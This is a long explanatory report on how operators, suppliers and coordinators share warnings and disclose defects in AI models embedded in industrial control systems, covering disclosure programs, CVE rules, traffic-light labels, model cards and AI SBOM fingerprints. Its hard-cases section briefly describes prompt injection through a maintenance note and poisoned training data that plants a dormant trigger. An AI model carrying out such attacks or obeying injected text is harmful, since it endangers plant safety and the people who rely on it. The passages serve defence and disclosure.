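# Sharing warnings and disclosing defects in AI used in operational technology

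## Operational technology, the AI inside it, and how warnings travel

Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and valves. Water works, power grids and factories depend on it, as do heating and door locks in buildings. A growing number of these systems contain an AI model or act on the output of one. Because a supplier may sell the same product to many plants, a model can go wrong in many places at once. Whoever notices the problem first has to work out who else runs the model, how to warn them, and when to tell the supplier and the public. Software security has had routines for this for more than twenty years, but they were designed mainly for attacks and software bugs, and only a few newer documents deal with AI inside a plant.

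### Why a plant differs from an office

A frozen controller can cut off a town's water, wreck a motor or injure someone, whereas a frozen office server holds up people's work. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore puts human safety first in OT and protection of the process second, while office computing puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

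Many industrial processes also run around the clock, so the operator, meaning the organisation that owns or runs the plant, usually can't just install an update and restart as an office would. Operators schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Both the supplier and the operator need to test an update before it is installed, and some systems need fresh validation afterwards. NIST puts the equipment's typical lifetime at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office equipment. Sometimes only one supplier can service it, and an operator that installs another company's software without that supplier's approval can lose support. NIST began revising the handbook in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), but these constraints come from the machinery and are unlikely to go away.

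*Legacy Systems, Real-World Impacts*, a SecurityWeek column by a vice president at the security company runZero, describes extreme cases such as vulnerable code on a circuit board hundreds of miles away in an oil field, and devices that nobody can reprogram, so the only fix is new hardware. Often the best an operator can do is isolate the device on its own section of the network and live with the weakness. Stoppages matter far more than in an office because "almost nobody has a spare backup factory."

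Plants also cannot always rely on their staff to take over manually. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS Institute survey figure from an industry coalition's report that only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. That figure concerns the loss of automation as a whole, so it matters a great deal where AI has replaced conventional control logic. It hardly matters where that logic is still in place, as it may be when an operator switches off an AI feature.

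### Where AI sits in a plant

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a workshop report that infrastructure operators had used AI tools for prediction and anomaly detection for years, and that generative models and agents (software that takes actions by itself) were newer.

In December 2025, nine government agencies published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre led the writing, joined by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security companies contributed. The guidance covers machine learning (models that learn patterns from data), large language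 models and AI agents, and the agencies say operators may also apply it to older statistical and rule-based automation. It is voluntary. The agencies also concede that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT.

The agencies show where AI appears using the Purdue Model, a long-established way to diagram a plant's networks in layers, from the physical equipment at the bottom to the business offices at the top.

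| Purdue level | What is there | An example of AI from the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Sensor readings serve as training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one machine or process | A lightweight, pre-trained model in the controller detects anomalies locally |
| 2: local supervision | Control software and operator screens for one process | A model picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
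| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians (stores of past readings) | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents streamline work between business and engineering teams |

Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions."

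Danger increases only roughly toward the bottom of the table, because it depends on whether a model's output reaches the equipment without a person in between. A level 2 model that only raises alarms leaves the decision to staff, although CISA and its partners warn that false alarms can cause downtime and mistakes. A model that adjusts control logic directly can let a problem escalate before anyone notices, which is why the agencies want limits on active control without human involvement.

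Some plants have another defence, a safety instrumented system, which is a set of sensors, logic and actuators that forces the process into a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. It is often independent of the ordinary controls and would stop some bad model outputs. But NIST says these systems are typically found in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes, so a water utility cannot assume it has one. Nor would a fixed threshold stop a model that wears out pumps or wastes power while every reading stays within limits. Someone has to notice those problems, and few people may be looking. Robert Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial AI adoption is moving faster than security monitoring. Lee runs Dragos, an OT security company with a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the joint guidance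 gives it some support by treating monitoring as something operators still need to set up.

### From model developer to plant

An operator can build its own model, buy a finished one, or have a supplier adapt one to the site. Several firms may handle a bought model. A model developer trains it, and a supplier builds it into a product and sells that to operators. An integrator then installs and connects the product and fits it to the plant's sensors and settings. Operators sometimes barely notice that they have acquired a model, because suppliers increasingly build AI into OT devices. CISA and its partners give the example of models that predict a power grid's frequency.

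Knowledge is scattered along this chain. The developer knows the training data but may not know any of the plants where the model runs. The supplier has the customer list, the integrator knows the local settings, and the operator's staff see what the model does in daily operation. A defect can enter at any of these stages, and the people who see the symptom can seldom find the cause.

When a model is copied, its defects are copied too. Unlike worn bearings, which fail at different times in different plants, copies of a model can fail together if they meet the same conditions, such as a cold snap unlike anything in the training data. They will not always do so, because sites use different settings and some retrain the model on their own data. A developer may also sell one model to several suppliers, each of which sells it to many operators under a different product name. The operators and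 the competing suppliers may not know that they share the same model.

Who owns the chain also affects repair. The slow updates described above are typical of controllers and their built-in software. Some AI-equipped devices, however, need an internet connection to work, and a supplier that hosts the model could in principle replace it overnight. This would make fixes faster, but it would also allow the model to change without the long testing that OT depends on.

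In an invented example, the pump case, one supplier's model, version 4.2, advises on pump control at 40 water utilities. Staff at one utility notice that the model's recommendations have stopped making sense. They do not know which other utilities run version 4.2, or whether the fault lies in the model or in their own settings.

### The existing tools for warnings

Such a utility might turn first to its sector body, an organisation that collects and passes on warnings within one industry. In the United States this is most often an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). MITRE (2017), a US non-profit research organisation, traces ISACs to federal directives of the late 1990s and early 2000s, with electricity and water among the first sectors to form one. Most are private non-profits funded by membership fees. The National Council of ISACs, their coordinating body since 2003, has 28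 member organisations and describes their remit as "all-hazards", covering physical as well as cyber threats. In principle, that could include a faulty model with no attacker involved, although CSET's workshop found the channels for such AI safety issues unclear.

Much of an ISAC's daily work is relaying what others publish. For example, CISA and four partner agencies published a guide to disclosure programs on July 15, 2026, and the next day WaterISAC, the water sector's ISAC, published a labelled summary, *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026).

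National cyber agencies such as CISA publish guidance and warnings across sectors. Some also act as coordinators, neutral parties that bring together the person reporting a problem and all the suppliers it affects. CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, is also a coordinator and hosts the reporting platform that CISA sponsors.

These bodies manage coordinated disclosure, which means telling affected parties in an agreed order, and the public once a fix or protective step exists or a deadline passes. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure) reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". CISA's process has five steps: staff collect and check reports, analyse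 the risk with the supplier, work with the supplier on a patch or other protection, give users time to apply it, and only then publish.

CERT/CC warns that direct contact between each pair of parties scales badly. With *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the 40 utilities and one supplier in the pump case form 820 pairs. If they communicate through a coordinator instead, they need 41 connections.

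CERT/CC defines coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a way of reducing an adversary's advantage, so it deals with weaknesses that someone can exploit. A model, however, can have a defect that involves no attacker. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* lists both OT and AI among the technologies it covers, but the legal authority CISA cites for the program concerns attributes of a product or procedure that could help defeat a security control, and a model that merely gives bad advice about pumps does not fit that description well.

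The same limit applies to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifiers, which let people in different organisations be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. Authorised organisations, often the supplier itself, assign them under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). Several of these rules suit shared models. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share one identifier, which operators need when one model sits inside differently named products. The rules also forbid granting or refusing an identifier solely because the product is AI. But behaviour with no security impact should not get an identifier, so if version 4.2 in the pump case has only lost accuracy, the utilities will have none to look up. A weakness in a product that was never publicly available should not get one either, which would seem to rule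 out a model that a supplier built privately for one utility.

A security advisory tells customers what is wrong and what to do. CISA's July 2026 guide, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, lists what an advisory should ideally contain: a description of the vulnerability, the affected products and versions, the root cause, and enough information for customers to judge their own risk. Customers also need to know whether anyone is already exploiting the vulnerability, how to fix it, and how to reduce the danger in the meantime. The guide recommends that suppliers publish advisories in a machine-readable format, without requiring a login. The interim advice may be the most useful part for plants, because they can wait weeks for an outage to install the fix.

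Before an advisory is public, people need a way to mark how far a warning may travel. They use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that an international forum of incident response teams maintains. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains them:

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** stays within the recipient's organisation.
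- **TLP:AMBER** may also go to that organisation's clients, meaning those who receive cybersecurity services from it, if they need to know.
- **TLP:GREEN** may circulate within a community, such as a sector, but not on public channels.
- **TLP:CLEAR** has no limit.

The labels are not legally binding and do not override disclosure laws. They work because people who break them stop receiving warnings, or fear they will. In the pump case, if two plant engineers discuss the model by phone and neither mentions a label, each should assume the conversation is TLP:CLEAR. If the first utility sends its ISAC a TLP:AMBER warning, the ISAC's management may forward it to members, but a member may not pass it to a neighbouring utility. Under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, the management also needs the sender's permission to forward it. A utility that receives the AMBER version needs permission to show it to its own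 software supplier, although the supplier is probably the only party able to fix the model. The sender can give that permission in the warning itself.

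## What counts as a defect in a model

A defect is behaviour of a model, or of the settings and software around it, that falls outside its stated purpose or performance limits, whether or not an attacker is involved. Some sources call this a "flaw". In the pump case, version 4.2 has a defect if it tells staff to run a pump against a closed valve. If an outsider can trigger that advice by feeding the model false readings, the defect is also a vulnerability, a weakness that someone can exploit. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to harm, such as a model that fails in frost at a plant where nothing would block a bad command. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has occurred, such as the pump burning out.

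### Three definitions side by side

People use these words differently. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adapts the disclosure routines of software security to machine learning. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source form for reporting all kinds of AI flaws. The CVE Program has the narrower purpose of giving each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier.

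| Source | Definition | What it admits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattell and colleagues | A flaw is unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the design | Attacks, bias and systematic errors, if they contradict the supplier's documentation | Errors within the expected rate, and weaknesses the supplier has already listed |
| Longpre and colleagues | A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, with or without malice | Very little |
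| CVE Program | A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a security policy | Weaknesses in any technology, including AI | Behaviour with no security impact |

The FLARE-AI wording is almost the same as the CVE wording, but it widens "security policy" to cover safety and other undesirable effects. It therefore covers a pump model that only gives bad advice. Because the policy can be implicit, a utility could report a dangerous recommendation even if the supplier had never promised anything about it. Under Cattell and colleagues' definition, the utility would need to cite a document.

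Longpre and colleagues give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition, a condition that may lead to an incident, and distinguish them only by saying that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. This is a problem for plants, because a weakness that an attacker can use calls for more secrecy than one that nobody can. Their form restores the distinction by including a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. "Incident" can also be confusing, because Longpre and colleagues use it for a real event with real consequences, whereas Cattell and colleagues sometimes use it for a single mistake by a model.

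### Model cards and an independent panel

Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues point out that a supplier learns almost nothing from a report of one spam message that slipped through a filter, while a repeatable way past the filter is worth reporting. Whether a mistake counts as a defect therefore depends on what the supplier said the model would do, and Cattell and colleagues propose that suppliers write this down.

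The document would be an extended model card. Model cards, proposed in 2019, describe what a model is for and how well it performs. The extended version states the system's intent, meaning its purpose and as many precise performance figures as possible. One example is a malware detector with a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1, so it may flag one harmless file in 1,000 and miss one malicious file in ten. These rates apply to the accumulated data of each customer with more than 100 endpoints. The card also states the scope, mainly by listing known weaknesses that the supplier can't or won't fix in the next year. It should cover the whole system, since a filter around the model may catch the model's errors.

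A report would then go through these steps:

1. The reporter submits sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. A single sample is acceptable.
2. The supplier checks that the samples support the report, and then whether the behaviour is in scope and contradicts the stated intent. It can reject the report or ask for more data, for instance because the samples are unrepresentative.
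3. If the supplier rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators. The panel may examine confidential data that the supplier would not show the reporter.
4. Once someone has accepted the report, the system keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, because a later version of the model can bring the fault back.

The panel exists because the supplier may be the only party able to verify a problem, and Cattell and colleagues think the supplier should not also be the only judge. They expect most reports to be settled without the panel.

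The obvious weakness is that the supplier writes the card and could set loose limits, or put a dangerous fault out of scope by listing it as known. The panel can recommend interim measures or public disclosure for a problem outside the card, but that power is meant for uses that have become common without the supplier foreseeing them. It may not help with a fault the supplier deliberately excluded. Some cards also contain too little to test a report against, and there is no standard for what they must contain.

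This remains a proposal. Cattell and colleagues planned a trial at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference. Their examples are mostly chatbots, image generators and malware detectors. A card for a pump model would also have to state physical conditions, such as the pump types and water temperatures its figures apply to.

### Where CVE identifiers stop

The current CVE rules took effect on August 25, 2026. Their examples of a security impact include giving an attacker more access and making a target less available. A pump that stops because a model gave bad advice is unavailable, but the word "target" implies that someone is attacking it.

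People who work on CVEs also tend to look for vulnerabilities in the software around a model. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the program's AI working group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves. NVIDIA takes the same position in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts entries from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI, and a model that is simply wrong does not fit naturally into any of these groups.

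Precedents for models themselves are few and not very consistent. Cattell and colleagues describe a CVE for a system from the security company Proofpoint, where an attacker with enough examples and scores could copy the model. Researchers also found a way to bypass the malware detection of another company, Cylance. CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about the bypass, but the bypass received no CVE.

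Two rules allow identifiers to be assigned in some borderline cases. If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, the organisations that assign identifiers should agree. If an assigner can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can at least discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. A cooperative supplier can therefore probably get an identifier for a doubtful defect, but neither rule covers a plain loss of accuracy.

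### Six hard cases

The details in these cases are invented. Suppose the card for version 4.2 states that 98 of every 100 hourly recommendations will fall within 5% of the flow an experienced engineer would choose.

Drift is a loss of accuracy over time that occurs because the data or the process no longer resembles the training data. For example, one utility connects a new housing estate, and version 4.2 becomes less accurate there over several months. If accuracy at that site falls below the stated limit while conditions remain within the card, the model has a defect and the supplier is responsible for fixing it. If the utility has installed a type of pump that the card excludes, the operator is using the model outside its scope and is responsible for the problem. The supplier could also argue that the 98% is an average over all 40 sites, which is why a per-customer rate like the one in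 the malware example is useful.

Model drift is very unlikely to receive a CVE. The CVE Program recognizes that changes over time can create new vulnerabilities, but its examples are encryption that faster computers can now break and plain-text protocols that people no longer tolerate. A drifting pump adviser gives an attacker nothing to exploit, though a drifting intrusion detector might. Even then, the program's rules advise against counting a bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.

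A model can have a defect even when its error rate is within the supplier's limit. Forty utilities receive 960 hourly recommendations a day between them, so a 2% error rate means about 19 bad ones. If these are spread thinly across the sites, they are ordinary errors that operators have to plan for, not a defect. But if all 19 occur at one utility, it gets bad advice for 19 hours out of 24 while the overall rate is still 2%. If the errors have a common cause in the training data, Cattell and colleagues would call them systematic, and the supplier should treat them as a defect.

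Some mistakes are unacceptable even once. Advice to run a pump dry might be one, and a good card would list it as such. A report of it would meet FLARE-AI's definition whatever the card contained, because the advice could violate an implicit safety policy. Neither pattern could receive a CVE unless an attacker could exploit it.

**A model can give a confident but false recommendation.** Version 4.2 displays "99% certain" beside advice to shut down a pump that the town needs. One such error proves little, since advice that is right 99 times in 100 is still wrong once. But if the utility's logs show that advice marked 99% is wrong one time in five, the displayed figure is misleading and the supplier's product has a defect, even if such advice is rare enough to keep the overall error rate under 2%. The model developer may have to retrain the model.

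A CVE becomes possible if an attacker can cause the false advice, for example by hiding instructions in a maintenance note that a language model reads (prompt injection). Cattell and colleagues report that prompt injection vulnerabilities in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, have received CVEs. In the maintenance note example, the CVE would probably apply to the application that passed the note to the model.

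**Poisoned training data** is data that someone has tampered with so that the model gives dangerous advice when a particular pattern of readings appears. The resulting fault is a defect, even though the model may pass every accuracy test until the pattern appears. The CVE wording fits this case better than Cattell and colleagues' because it covers "conditions" as well as behaviour, and so includes a dormant fault. Whoever trained the affected version is responsible. That is usually the developer or supplier, but it is the operator if staff retrained the model on their own corrupted readings.

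This is the strongest CVE candidate of the six. Under the rules, assigners may, but need not, treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, as with a backdoor. A copy that one utility retrained for itself would probably not qualify, because the product must have been publicly available at some point. Accidentally mislabelled data can cause an equally bad defect, but that defect doesn't qualify for a CVE unless it creates an exploitable weakness.

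If an integrator enters a pressure limit of 8 bar instead of 6, the model behaves as designed but uses the wrong threshold. Cattell and colleagues' definition therefore covers the error only if the card describes the whole system. Under the wider definition, which includes settings, the error is a defect and belongs to the integrator. It would belong to the supplier if 8 bar was the factory default or the manual was misleading.

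Under the CVE rules, assigners should similarly treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user makes. The threshold would still require a security impact. If the same integrator did the setup at 12 of the 40 utilities, those 12 need the warning most, and a notice about version 4.2 would needlessly worry the other 28.

**A hosted model changed without notice.** A supplier may run the model on its own servers and replace it overnight. The change alone is not a defect if the new model stays within its purpose and limits, even if it is unwelcome to an operator who has tested the old one. The problem in that case is the lack of notice, which a contract can address. If the new model's advice is worse than the model card allows, that is a defect, and the supplier is responsible for it even if the developer swapped the model without telling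 anyone.

Proving it is difficult. Cattell and colleagues note that users of hosted models usually can't see which version they are getting, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the supplier has changed the model. The utility would need inputs and outputs saved from before and after the change. A flaw in a hosted model can still qualify for a CVE, and the CVE Program has a tag for records about products that exist only as hosted services, but the new version would have to contain an exploitable weakness.

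### What CERT/CC has learned from AI reports

Before reports of AI flaws were common, Spring and Householder (2021) of CERT/CC ran a thought experiment in which flaws in learning algorithms and trained models received CVE identifiers. They traced the consequences from discovery to response. Academic researchers knew the algorithm flaws well, but Spring and Householder saw no clear line of communication from that community to people outside it.

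By the summer of 2023, researchers at CERT/CC's parent body, the Software Engineering Institute, saw an urgent need for a dedicated AI response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads that team's work, thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported because there was no formal way to report them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This is a judgement, since unreported flaws are hard to count.

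McIlvenny also says that reports often go to a single supplier, because someone who spots a problem in one product isn't checking whether other products share the same structural weakness. In the pump case, a report to the supplier of version 4.2 could fail to reach a competitor that bought the same model from the same developer. To address this, CERT/CC examines a reported flaw across platforms and then issues CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes. The Cylance case suggests that a note can cover problems that never receive a CVE. It is unclear whether CERT/CC would write one about a pump model that had only drifted.

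### Should operators report defects that no attacker can use?

The argument for reporting them has five premises.

1. *A defect can do serious damage without an attacker.* A motor that burns out on bad advice is as broken as one that a saboteur has wrecked. An attacker can choose the worst moment, so the expected damage may differ, but this premise is hard to dispute.
2. *Other sites may well have the same defect.* Longpre and colleagues note that some flaws can affect many general-purpose AI systems at once, and exact copies of one model are even likelier to share a defect. The premise is much weaker for drift that follows from one plant's own changes.
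3. *A warning would help those sites.* They could watch for the symptom, or switch off the AI feature before they meet the same conditions. This is usually true where staff can run the pumps without the model's advice.
4. *Existing channels do not reliably carry the warning.* The CVE system excludes most such defects by design, and a sector body that could pass them on may have no agreed way to receive them.
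5. *The warnings are worth the effort of handling them.*

If all five hold, operators should report a serious defect whether or not anyone could exploit it. The main objection is to the fifth. Models make mistakes all the time, so a wide definition could bring in so many reports that people overlook the few that matter. Cattell and colleagues themselves expect model errors to make up a significant share of any database of AI issues.

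At a CVE Program (2026) forum on July 30, participants said that AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities had brought more duplicates, false positives and invented findings, and that the workload was hard to sustain. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers so far in 2026. The narrow definition already applied to these reports, so it evidently does not keep volume down by itself. But the volume also leaves coordinators little capacity to handle reports about drifting pump models.

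Longpre and colleagues reply that a channel can accept all reports if it sorts them early. Their form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The third question is there to route illegal material to the proper authorities and will rarely matter to a water utility. The first two separate incidents from hazards and security problems from other defects, and they determine which questions come next, so a report about drift need not wait in the same queue as one about a backdoor.

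This answers part of the objection. Sorting questions help direct a report to the right place, but someone still has to check whether it is true and whether it is a duplicate. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers who filed real flaws, but leave the effect on sorting speed to future research. Cattell and colleagues' requirement that reports include samples contradicting a stated limit would remove many weak reports, but would mean more work for the reporter.

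Plants may also receive fewer reports than open-source projects do, because anyone with an AI tool can search public code for bugs, while the people who can observe a pump model are mostly staff at the utilities that run it. A form for these staff could begin with two more questions: did the behaviour exceed a stated limit, and does any other site run the same model with the same settings? The utility in the pump case can answer the first from its logs and the supplier's card, but it cannot yet answer the second.

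## How version fingerprints show which sites run the same model

A version fingerprint is a set of data that identifies exactly which model, settings and surrounding software a site runs. The first utility in the pump case could ask the supplier who else bought version 4.2, which is often the quickest route. This fails if the supplier doesn't answer, if integrators have changed the product since delivery, or if a competitor sells the same model under another name. In those cases, the utilities need a fingerprint they can compare among themselves. Cryptographic hashes work well for comparing files in software security, but they solve only part of the problem for AI.

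### How a hash identifies a file

A hash is a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a widely used algorithm, works as follows:

1. The program reads the file as a sequence of bytes, pads the end, and cuts the result into blocks of 64 bytes.
2. It starts from a fixed 256-bit number and scrambles each block into that number in turn.
3. The number that remains after the last block is the hash. People usually write it as 64 characters, using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f.
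4. Someone at another site runs the same algorithm on their own file. If the two hashes are equal, the files are the same for all practical purposes.

There are about 10^77 possible SHA-256 hashes, so two different files will not share one by accident, and nobody is known to have deliberately made two that do. Even a tiny change to a file produces an unrelated hash. The hash of "hello world" begins with b94d27b9, while that of "Hello World" begins with a591a6d4. An engineer can therefore see from the hashes that two files differ, but not by how much. Developers store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in one or more files, which can be hashed in the same way.

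A product name is much less reliable than a fingerprint. Friedman and Leiserson warn in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) that model names are not guaranteed to be unique, and that organisations reuse and abbreviate them. A reporting form that records only a model's name may therefore not identify the model. Version numbers are better, but nothing forces a supplier to change "4.2" whenever the file changes.

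*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines the difference formally. An identifier *i*, such as "version 4.2", refers to a configuration *r*(*i*; *c*), where *c* is the context, such as the site or the date. The identifier is stable over a set of contexts *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. Otherwise any claim that relies on it is "unbound", meaning that it may be true of the system that was tested, but nobody else can tell whether they have the same system. In the pump case, *C* is the 40 utilities. If an integrator quietly patched the model at three of them, "version 4.2 gives bad advice in frost" is an unbound claim. Identifying the model file by its hash avoids this problem, because the hash depends only on the file.

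### The fields in an AI SBOM

Operators need to keep these hashes somewhere, and they could use an AI software bill of materials (SBOM). An SBOM is a machine-readable list of a product's components, and an AI SBOM adds models and datasets. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies agreed on a set of fields for AI SBOMs in 2026. The French agency, ANSSI, announced them on May 13 in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), describing them as guidelines on what people can reasonably expect from such a list. WaterISAC shared them with water utilities the next day in *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026).

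The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts its fields into seven clusters, which cover the SBOM itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. Thirteen fields describe each model:

| Fields | What they contain | Use when comparing sites |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The producer's readable name for the model, plus any alternatives | A search term, too loose by itself |
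| Identifier | At least one software identifier, preferably in a common machine-readable format | A key for looking the model up in databases |
| Version and timestamp | The producer's version label, or "unknown", and the date of the latest update | Narrow the search and may expose an unannounced update |
| Producer | The firms that trained or fine-tuned the model | Connects products from different suppliers |
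| Description | Capabilities, known limitations and lineage, meaning the models this one derives from | Finds related models that may share a defect |
| Hash value and hash algorithm | The hash of the weights, the model file or a related file, and the algorithm that produced it | Proves an exact match |
| Properties and input-output properties | Architecture, size, data types and input preprocessing | Explain some differences in behaviour |
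| Training properties, licence and external references | Training methods, terms of use, and links to documents such as the model card | Help staff judge whether the behaviour is a defect |

The link to known vulnerabilities is in the security cluster rather than the model fields. It can be a fixed web link to the supplier's security page, and is meant to help users judge whether anyone can exploit a known vulnerability in the model or system. The link may therefore lead to no information about a pump model that has only lost accuracy. The performance cluster doesn't cover that loss either, since its examples are security benchmarks and operational figures such as uptime and response time.

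The guidance lets suppliers choose which files to hash, which makes it harder to compare plants. One supplier could hash only the weights and another a package containing the weights and a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for a language model), so their hashes for the same model would differ. A sector body that wants to compare hashes would first need to specify which files to hash. The guidance also has no dedicated field for a site's alarm thresholds or for the standing instructions (prompts) that a language model receives.

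The G7 agencies call the elements a minimum set but also say they are not mandatory, and Friedman and Leiserson object that this makes it hard to treat them as a minimum. They also consider fields such as "security controls" too open-ended to fill in consistently. Their smaller proposed set lists a model's supplier (whoever the buyer obtained it from) separately from its origin (the organisation that trained or published it). This would help in the pump case, because the same model sold by a competitor would have a different supplier entry but the same origin.

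CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency wrote with 17 partner organisations and published on July 29, covers software of every kind. It replaces a list from 2021 and adds three fields for every component: the hash value, the hash algorithm and the licence. Suppliers that leave out required information should now state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. An operator can ask the supplier for a model hash marked "withheld", but if it is marked "unknown", the supplier may have to ask the developer. CISA also wants suppliers to have a process for handling questions about redacted security information.

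In the July list, CISA and its partners allow an SBOM to omit files that are not code, so a supplier could argue that weights are data and leave them out. They also include no AI-specific fields and refer readers to the G7 text instead. An operator should therefore request both sets of fields and name the weights explicitly.

There is little evidence on how many suppliers provide AI SBOMs. Friedman and Leiserson describe practical implementation as "nascent". They count several companies that sell AI SBOM tools and at least two open-source projects, and know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep such records internally. These counts don't give an adoption rate, and figures for operational technology are even harder to find. The formats are also new. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM*, which covers AI records in one of the two most common SBOM formats, first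 appeared in March 2026. For now, most operators will probably get fingerprints only if their contracts require them.

### Same weights, different settings

Two sites can run identical weights and get very different advice. Suppose the pump model expects pressure in bar, but the software at one site passes it readings in pounds per square inch, which are about 14.5 times larger. Both sites' weights have the same hash, but only the site with the wrong units has the problem. Advice can also differ because of alarm thresholds or a language model's prompts.

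A signed manifest deals with this by covering everything that shapes the output:

1. The supplier lists every relevant file, including the weights, the preprocessing code, the default thresholds, any prompts and the software that runs the model.
2. It computes a hash for each file and writes the hashes into the list. A large model may come in several files, each with its own hash.
3. It signs the list with a private cryptographic key that only the supplier holds.
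4. The operator checks the signature with the matching public key, then recomputes the hashes on site. Any line that differs shows which part has changed.

The signature proves who made the list and that nobody has altered it since, but a supplier can still sign a defective model in good faith. G7 and CISA both include a field for a signature on the SBOM, so a supplier that lists all these files in its SBOM could use it as the manifest.

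The signature covers only what the supplier delivered, so the operator has to add to the fingerprint any settings that its staff or integrator changed later. Identical settings will produce different hashes if one site's export includes the date or lists the thresholds in a different order from another's. The supplier can prevent this with an export function that always writes the settings in the same order and leaves out dates and site names.

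### Compressed and fine-tuned copies

To fit a model onto a small industrial controller, a supplier may compress it, often by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly halves the file and changes its hash, but compression is meant to keep the model's behaviour much the same, so most defects probably survive. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, also changes the hash, and it may remove a defect, leave it alone or make it worse. An operator who finds no matching hash therefore can't conclude that the site is safe.

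Lineage records help to find such copies. The record for each derived model should give the parent's hash, the change made, and who made it. When a warning names a defective model, a program can trace each model in an operator's inventory back through its parent entries until it reaches the named model or runs out of entries. If even one entry is missing, the program can't trace the model any further back.

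Friedman and Leiserson call lineage critical for tracing inherited risks, but admit that it is hard to record after extensive retraining or the merging of several models. They also note that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. They would keep the lineage field and have suppliers mark any missing information. An entry of "lineage withheld" is of limited use to a utility, but it does show that the model may be related to others that a search by hash will miss.

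### Hosted models

When the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the operator has no file to hash. An operator whose model is sealed inside a controller has much the same problem, although the supplier may publish a hash of the controller's software.

Some hosts provide an identifier with each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis tested the most detailed one they knew of, OpenAI's "system_fingerprint" field, using 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names met their definition of stable, including those that OpenAI had pinned to a dated version. They see two possible remedies. One is attestation, which requires the host's cooperation because the host's own computers must produce cryptographic evidence of which software they are running. The other is behavioural fingerprinting, which anyone who can send the model questions can attempt.

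### Comparing behaviour instead of files

A behavioural test can be simple for a model that turns sensor readings into a number. Engineers save a few hundred sets of readings along with the model's recommendations. Later, or at another site, they feed in the same readings and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences between computers. They should do this on a copy or in a test mode, since feeding test readings to a model that controls live pumps could cause an incident.

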